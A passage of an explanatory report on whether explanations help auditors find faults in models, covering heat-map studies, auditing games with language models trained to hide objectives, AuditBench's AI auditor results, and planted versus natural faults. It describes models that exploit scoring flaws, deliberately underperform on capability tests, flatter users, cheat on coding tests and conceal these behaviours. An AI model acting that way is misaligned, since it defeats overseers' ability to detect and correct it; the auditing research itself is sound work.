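
| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants clearly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mostly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds, and some still recommended it. Most noticed that the heat maps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture.

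In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that heat maps can reveal this kind of fault. They trained a model on pictures in which birds always appeared against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, and the maps emphasised the backgrounds. So an explanation can contain evidence of a fault without leading people to a firm decision.

Most people can recognise a dog, which probably made it easy for participants to rely on the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues note that results might differ for a task in which participants have no expertise. Credit decisions are harder to judge from the predictions alone, because a refusal caused by a postcode looks much like any other refusal.

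The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of them learned in advance which irrelevant signals a model might rely on. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, or a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes.

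The participants used the same five-point scale. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations tested, only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively, and only when they had been warned. This makes sense, because TCAV can test only for concepts that someone has thought of, such as stripes. An auditor who already suspects that a model uses postcodes can test that directly, so explanations are most needed when the auditor has no suspicion yet.

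The bottom row shows why the sound models were necessary. People who saw the influential training images rated the faulty models lower than the control group did, but they rated the sound models no higher than the faulty ones. The explanations may have made them more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps directly, measuring how closely a sound model's map resembled one that highlights only the tag. On their scale, unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, even though the sound models did not rely on the tag. An auditor could easily mistake a sound model's map for proof of a fault.

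### Auditing games with language models

Researchers often run the planted-fault design on language models as a game in which one team trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit and others try to identify it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

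This result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, even if they had all worked under identical conditions. In another game from 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The same people can't play again once the organisers have revealed the answer, so comparing many kinds of explanation is expensive.

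*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are fairly obvious, such as flattering every user, and others are subtle, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained all the models to be less likely to disclose these behaviours.

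The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most tests it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation, it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and tool. These are some of the success rates:

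| Additional tool | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering, which changes the model's internal values to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Many answers that start with words chosen to draw out a confession | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
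| Many continuations of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

In the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts and returned all the results to the auditor. None of these tools needs access to the audited model's internal values. On some of the easier models, tools that read or change the internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

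Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor didn't follow up. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the known tests. A tool displayed internal features related to programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the auditor didn't use the tool at all. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue plain text but had to write each prompt itself, it never tried to.

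Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Something similar may have happened to the people who saw a suspicious heat map and recommended the model anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 is no longer among the best models, and stronger AI auditors may narrow the gap. But the results are a good reason to test an explanation together with the auditor who will use it.

The success rates in *AuditBench* are also generous. A regulator could not use an auditor's list of ten possible faults if only one were right. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure false alarms on sound models.

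False alarms seem to be common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read samples of a model's answers and described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. For a version of the Llama model without any planted behaviour, the auditor correctly concluded "none" in only 49% of attempts under one instruction to the model and 53% under another. It rarely reached that conclusion when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. Its mistaken findings were often vague, harmless-sounding goals that could fit almost any model.

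### Newer methods and human auditors

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests a small add-on that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. An AI auditor using the add-on did substantially better on the AuditBench models than with any earlier tool. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 models mentioned their hidden behaviour at least some of the time.

However, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested these add-ons on seven other planted behaviours. The add-ons missed some entirely, and in those cases consistently reported behaviours the model did not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński's new version detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It needs the model's training data, so an outside auditor could use it only with the developer's help.

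In November 2026, Shenoy and colleagues asked 25 people with varying experience of machine learning to audit records of AI safety experiments, some of which a researcher had deliberately corrupted. The auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sound. They had 90 minutes of working time and help from AI, and every 30 minutes they wrote down their confidence and five guesses about the cause.

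The human auditors did only slightly better than chance at telling the records apart and usually missed the cause, while the best AI auditors probably did somewhat better. Shenoy and colleagues warn that if such corruption is much rarer in practice than in their experiment, nearly all flags will be false alarms.

The auditors examined research records rather than a model, so the scores don't apply directly to credit audits. The design is still one of the most complete so far, with sound controls, repeated measures of confidence and separate scores for the verdict and the cause. The next step would be to compare auditors with and without explanations, which this study did not do.

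### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly giving a model extra training on one narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this training changes a small and recognisable part of the model, which may make it easier to audit. Natural faults can come from anywhere in the training data and may be harder to find.

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected surprising answers from ordinary language models and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short program's random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the calculation.

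Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted which edits would change a behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some tests it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal values. All three tools had helped auditors find planted faults, but none improved the predictions here. The result was the same when two other AI models made the predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planted faults look out of place. If a model has a secret word, a tool may reveal that the word is active inside the model although it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake, such as a variable called "max", is already visible, and the auditor needs to know that it caused the mistake. The tools almost never stated such a connection, and one did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

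The predictor could read the internal values but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore doesn't rule out that intervention methods, such as suppressing a feature, would help with natural faults.

Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make an explanation look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when an auditor asked for one. A real product with this problem would probably never reach an auditor.

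Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method that compares better and worse answers. The new models kept more of their general abilities. Where those abilities improved most, a tool for reading the model's internal values also tended to recover the hidden rule better. The same tool could therefore look useful or useless depending on how the hidden rule was planted.

They recommend three checks for a model with a planted fault. It should show the fault in the intended situations and no others, it should be about as capable as it was before the extra training, and its text and internal values should not contain obvious traces of that training. They also created medical models with more realistic faults. One was more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, and another chose lower doses for Asian patients.

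A regulator could fairly easily plant a fault of this kind in a credit model. It could train two models on the same loan records, but lower the recorded repayments in certain postcodes before training one of them. Both would be ordinary working models, and the fault would come from the data, as many real faults do.

### What a convincing trial would need

Very few experiments use people who audit for a living. The two studies from 1995 did, but they measured agreement or belief. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people searched for failures in generative AI, with and without help from AI agents, for 12 minutes each. The researchers call them auditors, but most had no experience testing AI systems this way. They suited a study of how to support beginners, and the researchers also interviewed four industry practitioners about the results. A bank examiner with 20 years of experience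 and several weeks for an audit might work differently.

A convincing trial would recruit such examiners and give them the material they normally receive. The group without explanations would also need proper tools, because an explanation will probably look helpful when compared with nothing. Auditors with black-box access can already switch the postcodes on test applications and see whether the decisions change, so an explanation has to help them beyond that.

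Most of these experiments used explanations from researchers who wanted the auditors to succeed. In some trials, a separate team could play the lender, choosing the comparison group for a SHAP chart and earning a reward if the auditors approve the model. This would test whether an explanation still helps auditors when its author doesn't want it to.

The trial should include natural faults too. Regulators could use old models whose faults were discovered later, provided the examiners have never heard of the cases. These models may also contain faults that nobody has found yet. An examiner who reports one would deserve credit, so the scorers would have to investigate unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms.

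The main obstacle is probably the auditors' time. With 82 faulty and 82 sound verdicts in each group, the trial needs 328 audits. If it recruited 41 auditors, as Swinney did, each would have to complete eight. At 90 minutes per audit, that is 12 hours each, or 492 hours in total. In practice, the trial would need more hours, because eight verdicts from one person are less informative than eight from different people, and a real credit audit takes much longer than 90 minutes.

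AI auditors could reduce the cost by trying many kinds of explanation first, so that human auditors test only the most promising ones. A lender's applicants could take part in a smaller, separate trial. They would read a refusal letter and say what they would do next, and the researchers could run an application with those changes through the model to see whether it is approved.
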